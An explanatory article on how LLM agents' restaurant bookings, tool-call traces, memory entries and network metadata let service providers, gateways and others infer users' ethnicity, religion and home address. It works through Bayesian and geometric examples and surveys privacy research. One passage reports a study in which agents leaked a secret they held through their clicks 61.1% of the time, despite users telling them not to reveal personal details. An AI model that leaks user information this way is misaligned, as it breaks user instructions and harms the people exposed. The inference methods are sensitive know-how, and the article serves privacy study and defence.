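# How AI agents' task histories, such as restaurant bookings, reveal sensitive personal attributes

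## What a task history is and who can read it

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling outside services, browsing websites or writing messages. The user's task history is the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. Most entries are mundane, but several together can suggest things the user never mentioned, such as their ethnicity, religion, health or home address. Parties other than the agent also hold these entries.

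Suppose a user named Dana asks an agent for ten restaurant bookings over two months. Six are at Persian restaurants. Seven are within a few streets of each other, nearly all on weeknights. Four include a request for halal meat, and one is a table for nine on the evening of the Persian new year. Dana never tells the agent where her family comes from or what she believes. Dana is fictional, but the fields in her records come from real systems.

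### What one booking leaves behind

Dana types that she wants a halal Persian restaurant near home for four people on Thursday at 7:30, because her mother is visiting. The request is usually the most detailed part of the record, since people give an assistant reasons that no booking form asks for.

The agent has to turn the sentence into tool calls, which are structured requests to outside services. Agents often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, each tool has a name and a list of parameters it accepts. The agent's software sends the name with a value for each parameter (the arguments), and the server returns a result. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a call as c = (e, t, a, r), where e is the server's address, t the tool's name and documentation, a the arguments, and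 r the result or an error message. A trace is the ordered list of these calls, without the conversation that led to them.

Dana's request would probably need two calls. The first is a search that specifies a cuisine, party size, time and area. The booking service can't interpret "near home", so the agent looks up her address and sends a postcode or coordinates. The service returns a list of restaurants with free tables, most of which she will never visit.

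The agent then sends a booking request. In sample code from PolyAI, a vendor of AI agents, the request that reserves a table through the booking service OpenTable contains a first name, last name, phone number, restaurant ID and free-text special request. The reply gives the party size and time. resOS, another restaurant booking system, takes the number of people, the date and time, and the guest's name, email address and phone number. Neither request has a field for cuisine, but anyone can find the cuisine by looking up the restaurant. "Halal" goes in the special request. The booking doesn't require any mention of her mother's visit, although an agent could include it there.

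Dana then gets a confirmation message, and perhaps another from the booking service by text or email. The last record the booking leaves is a memory entry, which is the part of the history, or a summary of it, that the agent keeps for later sessions. Memory designs differ. In the simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), the model writes a free-text summary after each session, adds it to the earlier summaries, and reads them all when the next session starts. An entry can be a plain account of the booking, or it can be a conclusion about Dana, such as "user eats halal", which is shorter and more useful to the agent.

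| Part of the record | What it holds for Dana's booking | Who ordinarily sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Persian, near home, Thursday 19:30, four people, halal, mother visiting | Agent and its provider |
| Search call and result | Cuisine, party size, time, area; list of free tables | Agent and provider, booking service, any gateway in between |
| Booking call and result | Name, phone number, restaurant, time, special request; confirmation | Agent and provider, booking service, restaurant, any gateway in between |
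| Confirmation message | Restaurant, time, party size | Agent and provider; the booking service if it sends its own |
| Memory entry | A summary, or a conclusion such as "eats halal" | Agent and provider |

### Who sees which part

An observer is any party that sees part of an agent's activity and could draw inferences from it. Much of the research assumes an honest-but-curious observer. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this observer as a recipient who doesn't send trick questions or attack anything, but may still draw conclusions from the information they receive. A restaurant manager reading the evening's bookings is one example.

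The agent's provider can see the most. When the agent runs on the provider's machines, everything in the table passes through them, including the remark about Dana's mother. People who dislike this can run an agent and its model on their own computer, which removes the provider's access but not that of the outside services.

The booking service receives only the calls that reach its own server, and MCP does not connect one call to the next because the protocol has no sessions. This gives Dana very little protection, since the service can link all ten of her bookings by the name and phone number in each. A single restaurant sees only its own guests' bookings, but that information may not stay in the restaurant. OpenTable offers restaurants and their partners "real-time guest and reservation data", according to its *API Documentation*. Klaviyo's *OpenTable data reference* lists the fields that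 a restaurant's marketing software can receive from OpenTable, including the scheduled time, the party size, tags such as "birthday" or "anniversary", and the guest's request. Dana's note to the kitchen about halal meat could therefore end up in a mailing-list tool.

Some agents click through the booking site as a person would instead of making a tool call, which leaves the site's operator with an access log. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a log shows which option the agent selected but not why.

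A gateway sits between the agent and many services. *GatewayBench* (2026) describes it as a single endpoint that gathers the tools of all the connected servers and presents them to the agent. AWS's AgentCore and LiteLLM are two examples. The gateway's operator can see Dana's restaurant bookings alongside her pharmacy orders, train tickets and calendar, and can link months of these records if her user identity stays the same between sessions. Items that are harmless separately may become revealing in combination, which Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) call compositional leakage in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*. In their example, a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a later recommendation each look innocent but together reveal that someone is having medical treatment.

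A network operator, such as an internet provider or the owner of an office firewall, sees much less of each task. From encrypted traffic, it can read the domain names an agent contacts, their order, the timing and the amount of data (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025, *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*). It can't see full web addresses, page contents or the user's prompt. Dana's internet provider could learn that her laptop contacted a booking site on Tuesday evening and then one restaurant's own site, but not that she asked for halal meat.

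This assumes that the agent runs on Dana's own machine, with no VPN and no encryption of the domain names. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the visits start there, and her internet provider sees mainly a connection to the agent. That connection may still reveal something about her. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) deals with traffic patterns that reveal which agent a person is using, and a specialised agent, such as one for planning halal meals, narrows down who its users are. With MCP, a service's developer can also mark an argument to be copied into the web request's header, where proxies and load balancers can read it, though the specification advises against doing this with personal information.

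Finally, anyone who obtains the logs later can read the task history. The MCP specification advises agent software to log tool usage for audit, and those logs can leak. Jeong and colleagues mention misconfigurations at OpenAI and Grok that exposed users' private prompts to public indexing. Kaneko and colleagues base their whole threat model on someone who obtains the accumulated record, knows nothing else about the user, and has a language model read the record. This person would see Dana's ten bookings together, even though they happened weeks apart.

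### Disclosure, inference and the guessing baseline

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that people commonly keep private or that the law protects, such as ethnicity, religion, health or home address. Huang and colleagues add a condition that suits task histories well, which is that the attribute should be able to influence everyday behaviour, such as diet or spending. Diabetes meets this condition, but a social security number does not because it doesn't affect choices such as where to eat.

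Direct disclosure means stating the attribute outright. Huang and colleagues count any message that contains the attribute's name or a variant of it, such as "diabetic" or "T1D" for diabetes. Attribute inference means working out an unstated attribute from indirect evidence. In their example, an agent arranging a hotel room for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The word "diabetes" never appears, but the travel coordinator can still guess it. Dana's note similarly names a dietary rule but not a religion, so a filter that searched her messages for the word "Muslim" would find nothing.

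An agent can make inferences about a user without necessarily violating her privacy. Dana would probably welcome an agent that infers her preference and stops suggesting steakhouses without halal meat. For Salha-Galvan and Xu, the problem is sensitive knowledge that goes beyond what the task needs or the user would expect, especially when the system keeps it, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the user. An inference can also be false. Dana may be booking for a colleague, or may just like the food.

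To judge how well an observer infers an attribute, we need to know how often a guess would be correct without any evidence from the user's history. This is the guessing baseline. Suppose a booking service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 are Christian and 100 are Muslim. An observer who reads nothing and labels everyone Christian is 90% accurate but identifies no Muslim users. A second observer reads the bookings and labels 180 people as Muslim, 80 of them correctly. This observer is right about 80 Muslims and 800 Christians, for an accuracy of 88%.

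The observer that read the bookings was right about 88% of people, slightly below the 90% it would have scored by labelling everyone as non-Muslim. But 44% of the people it labelled as Muslim were Muslim, compared with 10% of people picked at random, so its labels would be more useful to someone who wanted a list of Muslim customers.

A low accuracy figure can also mislead. If a city has 200 equally populous neighbourhoods, an observer who names the right one 30% of the time does sixty times better than chance. Kaneko and colleagues do not compare raw accuracy across attributes because the attributes in their simulations have from two to more than 200 possible values.

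Researchers set the baseline in different ways. Kaneko and colleagues report the score an observer would get by always choosing the most common category. Duan and colleagues have a language model fill in the profile from the list of attributes alone, without a trace. Huang and colleagues remove the sensitive records from the agent's memory, have the agent answer the same message again, and measure how often the recipient still names the attribute. They subtract that rate from their result, which also removes guesses based on the rest of the user's profile.

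### From Facebook likes to agents

The idea that trivial records reveal private traits predates language models. For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, an average of about 170 each, along with profile data and survey answers. They compressed the likes into 100 numerical components (30 for a few attributes with less data) and fitted a separate regression model for each trait. Given one person from each group, the models correctly identified which was which 95% of the time for African Americans and Caucasian Americans, 88% for gay and heterosexual men, and 82% for Christians and Muslims. Guessing scores 50% on this measure however unequal the groups are, whereas labelling everyone Christian would have been 90% accurate because 90% of the sample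 was Christian. Few likes stated the trait directly. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and the models used weaker but more popular signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Kosinski and colleagues expected similar results from search queries and purchase histories, and warned that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone.

Each of those models needed hundreds or thousands of people whose traits were already known. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models can infer traits without this step. The study gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels. For example, it concluded from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" that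 the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. However, the labels came from human readers who had worked out the attributes from the same profiles and felt at least fairly certain, so the test left out people whose comments revealed little, and the main results include no guessing baseline. The savings are harder to dispute. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. Later work has moved from what people write to what their agents do, such as the arguments in a tool call, the domains an agent contacts or the option it clicks on a registration page. Users write almost none of this material, and many never see it.

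## How restaurant bookings can point to ethnicity and address

To judge what Dana's bookings reveal about her ethnicity, an observer needs to know how common the ethnicity is among users, and how much more often its members make such bookings than other people do. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the two. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

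Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person has the attribute, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't. The evidence raises the odds if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. Odds of a to b convert to a probability of a/(a + b).

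The two worked examples below, one for ethnicity and one for address, are illustrations with invented numbers.

### Ethnicity from cuisine

Suppose 5% of a booking service's users belong to an ethnic group G. Members of G choose cuisine C in 40% of their bookings, and everyone else chooses it in 10%. The likelihood ratio of a C booking is 40/10 = 4, so one such booking raises the odds that the user belongs to G from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

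Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 users, 500 are members of G and 9,500 are not. On a given evening, 200 members and 950 non-members would choose C. An observer who assumed that everyone booking C that evening belonged to G would be wrong about 950 of the 1,150 people.

Suppose that six of a user's ten bookings are for C. The other four count against membership, since members book something else 60% of the time and non-members 90%, a ratio of 2/3. The observer can multiply all ten ratios if the bookings are independent, meaning that once we know whether someone belongs to G, one booking doesn't help predict the next. The product is 4⁶ × (2/3)⁴, or about 809, which raises the probability that the user belongs to G to about 98%.

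Few people eat out this way. They return to a favourite restaurant or follow a partner's taste, so after the first visit, later ones are likely whatever their ethnicity. Suppose the six C bookings provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. The product falls to 4² × (2/3)⁴, or about 3.2, and the probability to about 14%. This is lower than after a single C booking, because the four bookings elsewhere still count in full. If those four also overlap and provide only as much evidence as one, the probability is 36%.

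| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of belonging to G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| One C booking | 4 | 17% |
| Six C bookings out of ten, all independent | 809 | 98% |
| The same ten, with the six worth two | 3.2 | 14% |
| The same ten, with the six worth two and the four worth one | 10.7 | 36% |

The 98% figure looks less plausible because it implies that almost no non-members strongly favor C. Under independence, about 56 of the 500 members would have exactly six C bookings in ten, but only about one of the 9,500 non-members would. Most cities have more enthusiasts for a cuisine than that. If 1% of the non-members choose C for 60% of their bookings, while non-members as a whole still average 10%, about 24 of these enthusiasts would also have exactly six C bookings in ten, and the probability would fall to 69%.

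This gap leads to overconfident and stereotyped inferences. An observer who treats each return to the same restaurant as new evidence will become nearly certain that someone belongs to G when that person merely shares a habit with the group, such as a member's husband or someone who works next door to the restaurant. An observer who also ignores the 5% starting point makes a cruder mistake by concluding from "members of G often eat C" that "people who eat C are usually members of G".

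*Interpretable Machine Learning for Privacy-Preserving Pervasive Systems* (Baron and Musolesi, 2017) applies this multiplication to real location records. It describes a tool to warn people what their Foursquare check-ins, which are posts that record a visit to a particular place, could reveal about them, such as their political opinion, gender or religious belief. For each possible class f, such as "liberal" or "conservative", the tool starts with the share of users in that class, P(f), and multiplies it by P(c | f), the probability of the check-in given the class, for every check-in c. It then picks the class with the largest product. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes because it treats the check-ins as independent. It can often pick the right class despite this assumption, but the probability it gives that class is likely to be too high. The tool would also show users how much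 each check-in contributed to the result.

### Address from "near home"

Suppose a user twice asks for a table "within 800 m of home", and the agent books two restaurants that are 1.2 km apart. An observer who knows about both requests can draw a circle with a radius of 800 m around each restaurant, and the home must lie where the circles overlap.

Each circle covers π × 0.8², or about 2.0 square km. At 10,000 people per square km, that is about 20,000 people. For two circles of radius r whose centres are a distance d apart, the area of the overlap is:

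2r² arccos(d/2r) − (d/2)√(4r² − d²)

With r = 0.8 and d = 1.2, the overlap is 0.29 square km, where about 2,900 people live. It is a thin lens, about 1.1 km long and 400 m across at its widest point. The second request therefore rules out about 86% of the people in the first circle. A third restaurant in another direction would probably shrink the area again, but ten bookings at one restaurant would not, because they all produce the same circle.

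The method fails if the user was staying with a friend, moved between the two bookings, or has an agent that doesn't treat 800 m as a strict limit. It still works if 800 m is a walking distance, since the straight-line distance can't be longer than the walk.

An observer can often get Dana's address without any geometry. If her agent orders a taxi to the restaurant or has a meal delivered, the pickup or delivery field contains her address. A search call that contains her home coordinates also reveals where she lives. These are cases of direct disclosure, and a study that counts them as successful inferences will overstate what an observer can work out. The difference also matters to Dana, because blanking the address field would stop a service from reading her address there but would leave the two circles unchanged.

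### Combining the two estimates

If 5% of the 2,900 people in the overlap belong to G, an observer who was certain that the user belongs to G could cut the list to 145 people. At 98% confidence, each of those 145 has about a 0.7% chance of being the user, which is about 20 times the chance from location alone. At 14% confidence, the chance drops to about 0.1%, or about three times the chance from location alone, and the user is more likely to be among the other 2,755 people.

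This step assumes that the observer has a list of residents and their ethnicities, and that G's share of the overlap is the same as its share of the service's users. It also assumes that cuisine and location are independent clues, which is probably the weakest assumption because restaurants serving C tend to open where members of G live. If members make up 20% of the overlap, the starting odds are 1:4 instead of 1:19, and the ten bookings that gave a 14% probability of membership now give 44%. But everyone in that neighbourhood has more C restaurants within 800 m, so non-members there probably choose C more than 10% of the time. An observer who raises the starting odds without raising the 10% counts the neighbourhood's effect twice.

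*Explore Spatiotemporal and Demographic Characteristics of Human Mobility via Twitter* (2015) estimated the ethnicity of Twitter users in Chicago by combining their surnames with their home neighbourhoods. A US Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames gave the probability that someone with a given surname belonged to each ethnic group, and census figures for the user's home area gave a second probability. The study combined the two and assigned each user to the group with the highest result. Restaurant bookings usually include a surname, so a booking service could make the same estimate without looking at the cuisine.

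*FindYou*, by Riederer, Echikson and colleagues, describes a simpler method, used on a website where people could see what their own location data revealed. The site looked up the ethnic makeup of each census tract a person had visited, typically a few city blocks, averaged the figures, and predicted the largest group. This treats a visitor as a typical resident, so if Dana's Persian restaurants are in mostly white districts, every visit counts as evidence that she is white. The designers chose the method because users could understand it, and said that even inaccurate predictions would show people what others could do with their data.

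### Evidence from reviews, check-ins and payments

Researchers studied these links in other records before LLM agents were booking tables. The study closest to the cuisine example is *How Segregated Is Urban Consumption?* by Davis, Dingel and colleagues (2019), which analysed 18,015 Yelp restaurant reviews that 440 New Yorkers wrote between 2005 and 2011. To find the reviewers' homes, the researchers searched the reviews for 26 phrases such as "close to me" and "my apartment", which are the same kind of clue as Dana's "near home". They then read the matching reviews and averaged the coordinates of the places that appeared to be near home. They judged race from profile photos, using three groups: Asian, black, and white or Hispanic.

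They then fitted a model of how reviewers choose between restaurants, accounting for travel time, price, rating and neighbourhood. The coefficient for Asian cuisine was 0.886 for Asian reviewers and 0.307 for white or Hispanic reviewers. Other things being equal, Asian cuisine therefore raised a restaurant's appeal by a factor about 1.8 times as large for Asian reviewers as for white or Hispanic ones (the exponential of the difference between the coefficients). The invented example used a ratio of 4. With a ratio of 1.8, members of G would choose C in 18% of bookings instead of 40%, and six C bookings out of ten would give a probability of about 55% that the user belongs to G, even if the bookings were fully independent.

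The ratio for one community could well be higher, because "Asian" covers many cuisines and groups of people. The figure of 1.8 also excludes the effect of neighbourhood. Asian reviewers were more likely to visit restaurants in areas with more Asian residents, whatever the restaurants served, so raw bookings might show a bigger difference. However, Davis and colleagues found that halving the travel time to a restaurant made a visit two to nearly four times as likely, so much of a person's dining history reflects where they live and work. They also found that restaurant visits were only about half as segregated as homes, which suggests that Dana's address would reveal more about her ethnicity than her choice of restaurants does. The study can't show how much the evidence from repeat visits overlaps, because it assumes that people review each restaurant at most once.

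Pang and Zhang (2017) tried to predict race directly from check-ins. For *DeepCity*, they collected about 43 million Instagram check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and London, and kept users with at least 20. Face-analysis software labelled each user as Asian, white or African from their profile photo. The system built a numerical profile of each user from the places and hours of their visits, giving more weight to places whose visitors differed from the general mix. It then trained a classifier on 70% of the users and tested it on the rest.

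Pang and Zhang scored the race predictions with macro-F1, which measures how well a method finds each group's members without mislabelling others, and gives each group equal weight. Putting everyone in the largest of the three groups would score less than 0.34. DeepCity scored 0.72 in New York, 0.66 in Los Angeles and 0.62 in London, while three other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.46. One of those three, the technique that had worked well on Facebook likes, scored 0.31 and 0.32, which is not clearly better than guessing.

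DeepCity's scores may be too high. As Pang and Zhang describe the procedure, they weighted the places using users' race labels before setting aside the test users, so the profiles could contain some information about the test users' labels. The scores also measure agreement with face-analysis software, which makes mistakes.

Riederer, Zimmeck and colleagues, in *I Don’t Have a Photograph, but You Can Have my Footprints*, compared how far Instagram users of different apparent ethnicities travelled in a day. Crowd workers judged ethnicity from the photos of 1,015 users in the New York and Los Angeles areas. Differences in travel distance were statistically significant in 8 of 18 comparisons between white users and a minority group, and in 1 of 18 between minority groups. The study compared group averages and did not try to predict any individual's ethnicity from them.

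Researchers often assumed that a person's home was the place where they checked in most. *Inferring Fine-grained Details on User Activities and Home Location from Social Media* (2016) reports that this rule was 85% accurate in earlier work that divided the map into 25 by 25 km cells, but that it performs poorly when someone visits several places about equally often. *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (2019) cites a study that identified the correct home city for about 78% of Foursquare users. Some of that accuracy doesn't depend on check-ins, because guessing the largest city for everyone would also be right some of the time.

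Neither result is nearly precise enough to identify an address. A 25 by 25 km cell is more than 2,000 times as large as the overlap between the two circles. The rule also wouldn't work on bookings, because they don't include the home and Dana's most-visited place is a restaurant. Check-ins sometimes do disclose the home directly. *Privacy and the City* (2015) mentions research in which some Foursquare users regularly checked in at residential addresses.

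Payment companies can track where a person dines without seeing any bookings. *Profiling US Restaurants from Billions of Payment Card Transactions* (2020) aimed to infer restaurants' attributes from card payments, and noted that a company could combine such information with its transaction data to produce a "cuisine signature" for each cardholder. It didn't predict anyone's ethnicity. *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction* (2017) predicted personal characteristics from the sequence of a customer's bank transactions. One reason it gives is that many users are reluctant to provide this information because of privacy concerns.

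Purchases can be revealing when there are enough of them. *Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) used surveys that asked American adults thousands of yes-or-no questions about what they bought and owned. Its models could tell whether someone was in the top or bottom quarter of household income 85% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since the two groups were made the same size. Leaving out the middle half of the population made this easier. The most informative brand in any year was the iPhone in 2016, which alone identified the income group 69.8% of the time.

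The same study gives some idea of how clues overlap. In 2009, knowing whether someone watched *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show, was enough to distinguish liberals from conservatives 57% of the time. Knowing every programme they watched raised this only to 71%. Most other programmes were weaker clues, and because people who watch one political talk show tend to watch similar ones, each extra programme adds less than it would by itself.

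Some clues have no obvious connection to the attribute they reveal. According to Privacy International's *Consumer behaviour closely predicts politics, race, income, education, gender*, which summarises research by Bertrand and Kamenica, the two products that best predicted that someone was white in 2016 were a pet and a flashlight. A person checking their own purchases for sensitive entries would probably not think to remove either.

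### What a language model adds

The designers of the earlier systems had to choose in advance which fields to use. A language model has already learned a good deal about cuisines, neighbourhoods, religious holidays and dietary rules. It can match the date of Dana's table for nine to the Persian new year without a built-in holiday calendar. It can also use structured records. Staab and colleagues found that language models made strong predictions on a limited set of attributes from US census data without any training examples, even compared with classifiers trained for the task.

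A model can also combine different kinds of clues. Suppose a user asks for one booking that finishes before sunset on a Friday, another with no pork, and a third with a step-free entrance. A system with only the restaurants' locations would miss all three clues. Observant Muslims and observant Jews commonly avoid pork, but the Friday deadline suggests the Jewish Sabbath. Seventh-day Adventists, a Christian denomination, also begin their Sabbath at sunset on Friday and avoid pork, so these two clues don't prove the user is Jewish. The request for a step-free entrance may mean that the user has a disability, or that someone is bringing a pram or an elderly parent.

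Clues this different probably overlap less than six visits to one restaurant do, so an observer has more reason to treat them as separate evidence. However, the association between halal food and Islam doesn't show how many of a particular service's halal bookings come from non-Muslims. Without that number, a model can make the same errors as the observer in the cuisine example, and researchers have to test it on real people's data to find out how often it does.

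Models can estimate some of the missing numbers from public information about restaurants. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Walls in Cities*, had a language model read the names, reviews and photos of places in four US cities to help predict how far the racial mix of each place's visitors differed from that of the city. The model first listed nine factors that attract or deter different groups, starting with culturally themed offerings such as South Indian cuisine. The full system, which also used population figures and information about neighbouring places, improved R², the share of the variation that a model explains, by 22.79% over a baseline that used only the racial make-up of the local area. The study predicts a place's clientele, not the race of any customer, but an observer could use such estimates in place of the invented 40% and 10%.

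Language models are also much faster than human readers. Staab and colleagues took roughly 13 minutes to label each Reddit profile by hand, and at that rate one person would need more than a century of full-time work to get through a million customers. A model can read all of their histories, including those of people nobody had a particular reason to investigate.

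## Why this leakage is described as a side channel

Dana's bookings give people evidence about her religion and family, even though they never asked about either. Several researchers call this a side channel, a computer security term for an unintended route through which observable behaviour reveals information about a secret. They apply the term to quite different routes, and it fits some better than others.

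### Finding a key with a stopwatch

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker can find a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. The computer calculates yˣ mod n, the remainder from dividing yˣ by n, where x is the key. The attacker knows n and can see the message y.

In a simple version of the calculation, the computer works through the key one binary digit at a time. It multiplies a running result by y if the digit is 1 and skips that step if the digit is 0. Either way, it then squares the result and moves to the next digit. Multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others.

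Suppose the attacker already knows the first few digits. For each message, they can repeat the computer's work up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take. If the messages with a slow predicted multiplication take longer overall, the computer probably multiplied, so the next digit is 1. If the predictions don't match the times, the digit is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same measurements to find the following digit. In Kocher's test on a 120 MHz Pentium, 250 measurements were enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one 88.5% of the time at a given step. The attacker can also detect a wrong guess soon afterwards, because the later predictions stop matching the times.

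In a timing attack, the attacker measures how long a computer takes to use a secret key, without breaking into the computer. A single measurement reveals almost nothing, but the timing depends on the key by fixed rules, so enough measurements lead to the right key. Each of Dana's restaurant bookings also adds a little evidence, but ten bookings may only repeat one clue.

### From physical signals to machine learning

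Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, extended the term "side channel" from physical by-products of a calculation, such as timing and power use, to leaks that need no physical measurement. A deployed model is surrounded by other components, such as filters that remove duplicates from the training data or block certain outputs. Under their definition, a privacy side channel exists when an attacker can learn significantly more about the training data or users' queries by probing these components than a similar attacker could learn from the model alone.

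One of their examples is a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. If the filter blocks a passage, the user learns that the passage was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Another example is a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated item. To check whether a particular image is in the training data, an attacker can add a copy with a wrong label. If the trained model shows no sign of the wrong label, the filter probably deleted the copy because the original was there too. Developers add both filters partly to protect privacy.

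A restaurant booking doesn't meet this definition, because the secret is Dana's ethnicity or religion rather than training data or a query, and an honest-but-curious booking service doesn't probe anything. Duan and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a precedent when they call the record of an agent's tool calls a "behavioral side channel". By then the term had been applied first to physical by-products, then to software components, and then to an agent's ordinary behaviour.

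### When an agent's choice depends on a secret

Shahriar and colleagues give a formal definition for agents that browse websites. An agent does one task on a first website, where it learns a secret S about the user, and then a second task on another website. The second site's operator sees an action O, such as which option the agent clicks. The operator may also have other information, V, including its own cookies and the page's loading time. A behavioural side channel exists if, for some action o and some two values s and s′ of the secret:

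Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

The comparison keeps the second task, the page and V the same and changes only the secret. One of the secret's two values can be "none", meaning the agent never did the first task and learned nothing.

In the main example, an agent reads a trade union's membership list and later registers the user for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or independently. If agents that have read the list click the union option more often than agents that haven't, the website's access log carries information about union membership.

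The same test works for restaurants. Suppose Dana asks for a table for four near a theatre, and five restaurants suit her equally well. All serve halal meat, and one is Persian. Earlier in the session, the agent read a family email mentioning that her parents came from Iran. If agents choose the Persian restaurant in 60% of sessions where they have read such an email and 15% of sessions where they haven't, there is a side channel. The likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, the same as for one booking in the cuisine example. In general, the inequality means that some action has a likelihood ratio other than 1.

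Shahriar and colleagues define a leak as a single session in which the agent takes the action that matches the secret it holds, and a channel as a pattern over many sessions. An agent might choose a Persian restaurant because it was first on the list, so one match doesn't prove that the secret influenced the choice. For this reason, the researchers also run sessions in which the agent skips the first website. In their tests, agents that held a secret took the matching action 61.1% of the time, although the user had told them not to reveal personal details.

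Two further conditions narrow the definition. First, a fact doesn't count as a secret if V already determines it. If a booking service can tell Dana's background from her surname, it learns nothing more about it from her agent's choice. Second, every option on the page must complete the task, and at least one must reveal nothing without being slower, more expensive or worse than the others. Otherwise, the test could not distinguish a careless choice from a forced one.

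The inequality has no minimum size, so a shift from 15% to 16% would count as a channel, though it would be of little use. Meeting the definition shows that information leaks, but how much leaks has to be measured separately.

### What each observer could recover

Duan and colleagues begin with the whole record instead of one choice. In their benchmark, PrivacyTrace, each simulated user has a profile of 17 attributes that shapes the tasks they bring to an agent. The agent's work leaves a trace T of tool calls, and an observer sees only part of it:

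X = O_ω(T)

Here O_ω is a filter, not an action as in the previous formula. ω specifies which servers' calls the observer sees and which parts of each call, such as the arguments or the results. A booking service and a gateway therefore have different filters. A language model then predicts the whole profile from X.

This model includes everything the observer can read, whether or not the agent could have avoided sending it. If Dana herself asks for a Persian restaurant, the agent has no neutral option, so her request does not meet Shahriar and colleagues' conditions. PrivacyTrace treats it like any other evidence. In an example from Duan and colleagues, the coordinates that a map service returns may reveal where a user is, and the user's travel times and modes of transport may suggest a health condition and a religion, even though the travel requests could all be necessary.

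### Three routes under one name

The phrase "side channel" therefore covers three routes by which an agent can reveal a sensitive attribute. Traffic metadata is the closest to Kocher's case. Dana's internet provider can't read the encrypted data it carries, but it can see the data's timing and volume, which are by-products that nobody intends as a message.

An agent's choices can act as a side channel because a click on one website can reveal what the agent read on another. The website receiving the click has no access to that earlier page, so the information reaches it only through the agent. The term fits less obviously here because the website is supposed to receive the click, but the click needn't depend on what the agent read elsewhere.

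The content of a request is the hardest to call a side channel. When Dana's note about halal meat reaches the kitchen, the staff are reading a message meant for them. One could fairly object that nothing has leaked by a side route, and that the staff have only drawn a conclusion from what they were told.

This leakage is usually described as a side channel because the attribute was never part of the message. Dana meant to tell the kitchen how to prepare her food, but her request also revealed her religion. Computer security has an old precedent in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which asked how to stop a program from passing on information while it runs. One possible route was the bill a service sends for its work, a legitimate message that can carry more than the amount owed. Lampson reserved the term "covert channels" for routes that nobody intended to carry information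 at all.

The reply is right about Dana's intentions, but its reasoning is too broad, because almost any message has implications that its sender didn't intend. For example, a first name suggests a gender and a postcode suggests an income. If all of these are side channels, the term means little more than "evidence".

A more useful test is whether someone could stop the leak without changing the task. This is possible with Kocher's timing attack. The computer can disguise each message with a random number before the calculation and correct the result afterwards, so the attacker can no longer predict the times but the answer is the same. Similarly, a VPN can hide the domain names from Dana's internet provider without changing her booking, and an agent can register her for the event without clicking the union route. But nobody can remove "halal" from the note and still get her the right dinner.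 Some content can be removed without changing the task, such as exact home coordinates in a search that needed only a district. For the rest, "inference from content" is a more accurate description than "side channel", because removing the cue would change the task.

### Whether inference is itself a violation

Salha-Galvan and Xu agree that a useful assistant has to make inferences about its user, but they distinguish two kinds of leakage that the term "side channel" tends to blur. Inferential leakage is what the system itself works out about a user, while behavioural leakage is what other people can learn from the system's recommendations and actions. This distinction addresses a separate objection, that there is nothing wrong with an observer learning about the user because the assistant has to make inferences anyway. Dana's agent may need to infer that she prefers halal restaurants, but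 it doesn't follow that a website operator should be able to see this in its clicks.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defend inference on different grounds. They were replying to a working paper about the privacy protections in the 2020 US census. That paper found that people could predict voters' ethnicity from their surname and address about as accurately with the protected census data as with the older data, and concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues compare this prediction to inferring a smoker's cancer risk. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and some finished before he was born. In the same way, a link between surnames, places and ethnicity is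 a fact about a population, and the prediction for a particular person changes if they move or change their name.

This is a strong argument about the people whose data went into the statistics. A booking service that learns from a million customers how often members of each group choose Persian food has not exposed any of them by doing so. The argument is weaker for Dana, whose own bookings are the input to the prediction. In the smoking example, someone has told us that the man smokes. The argument doesn't address whether they should have, or what an insurer may do with what is inferred about him.

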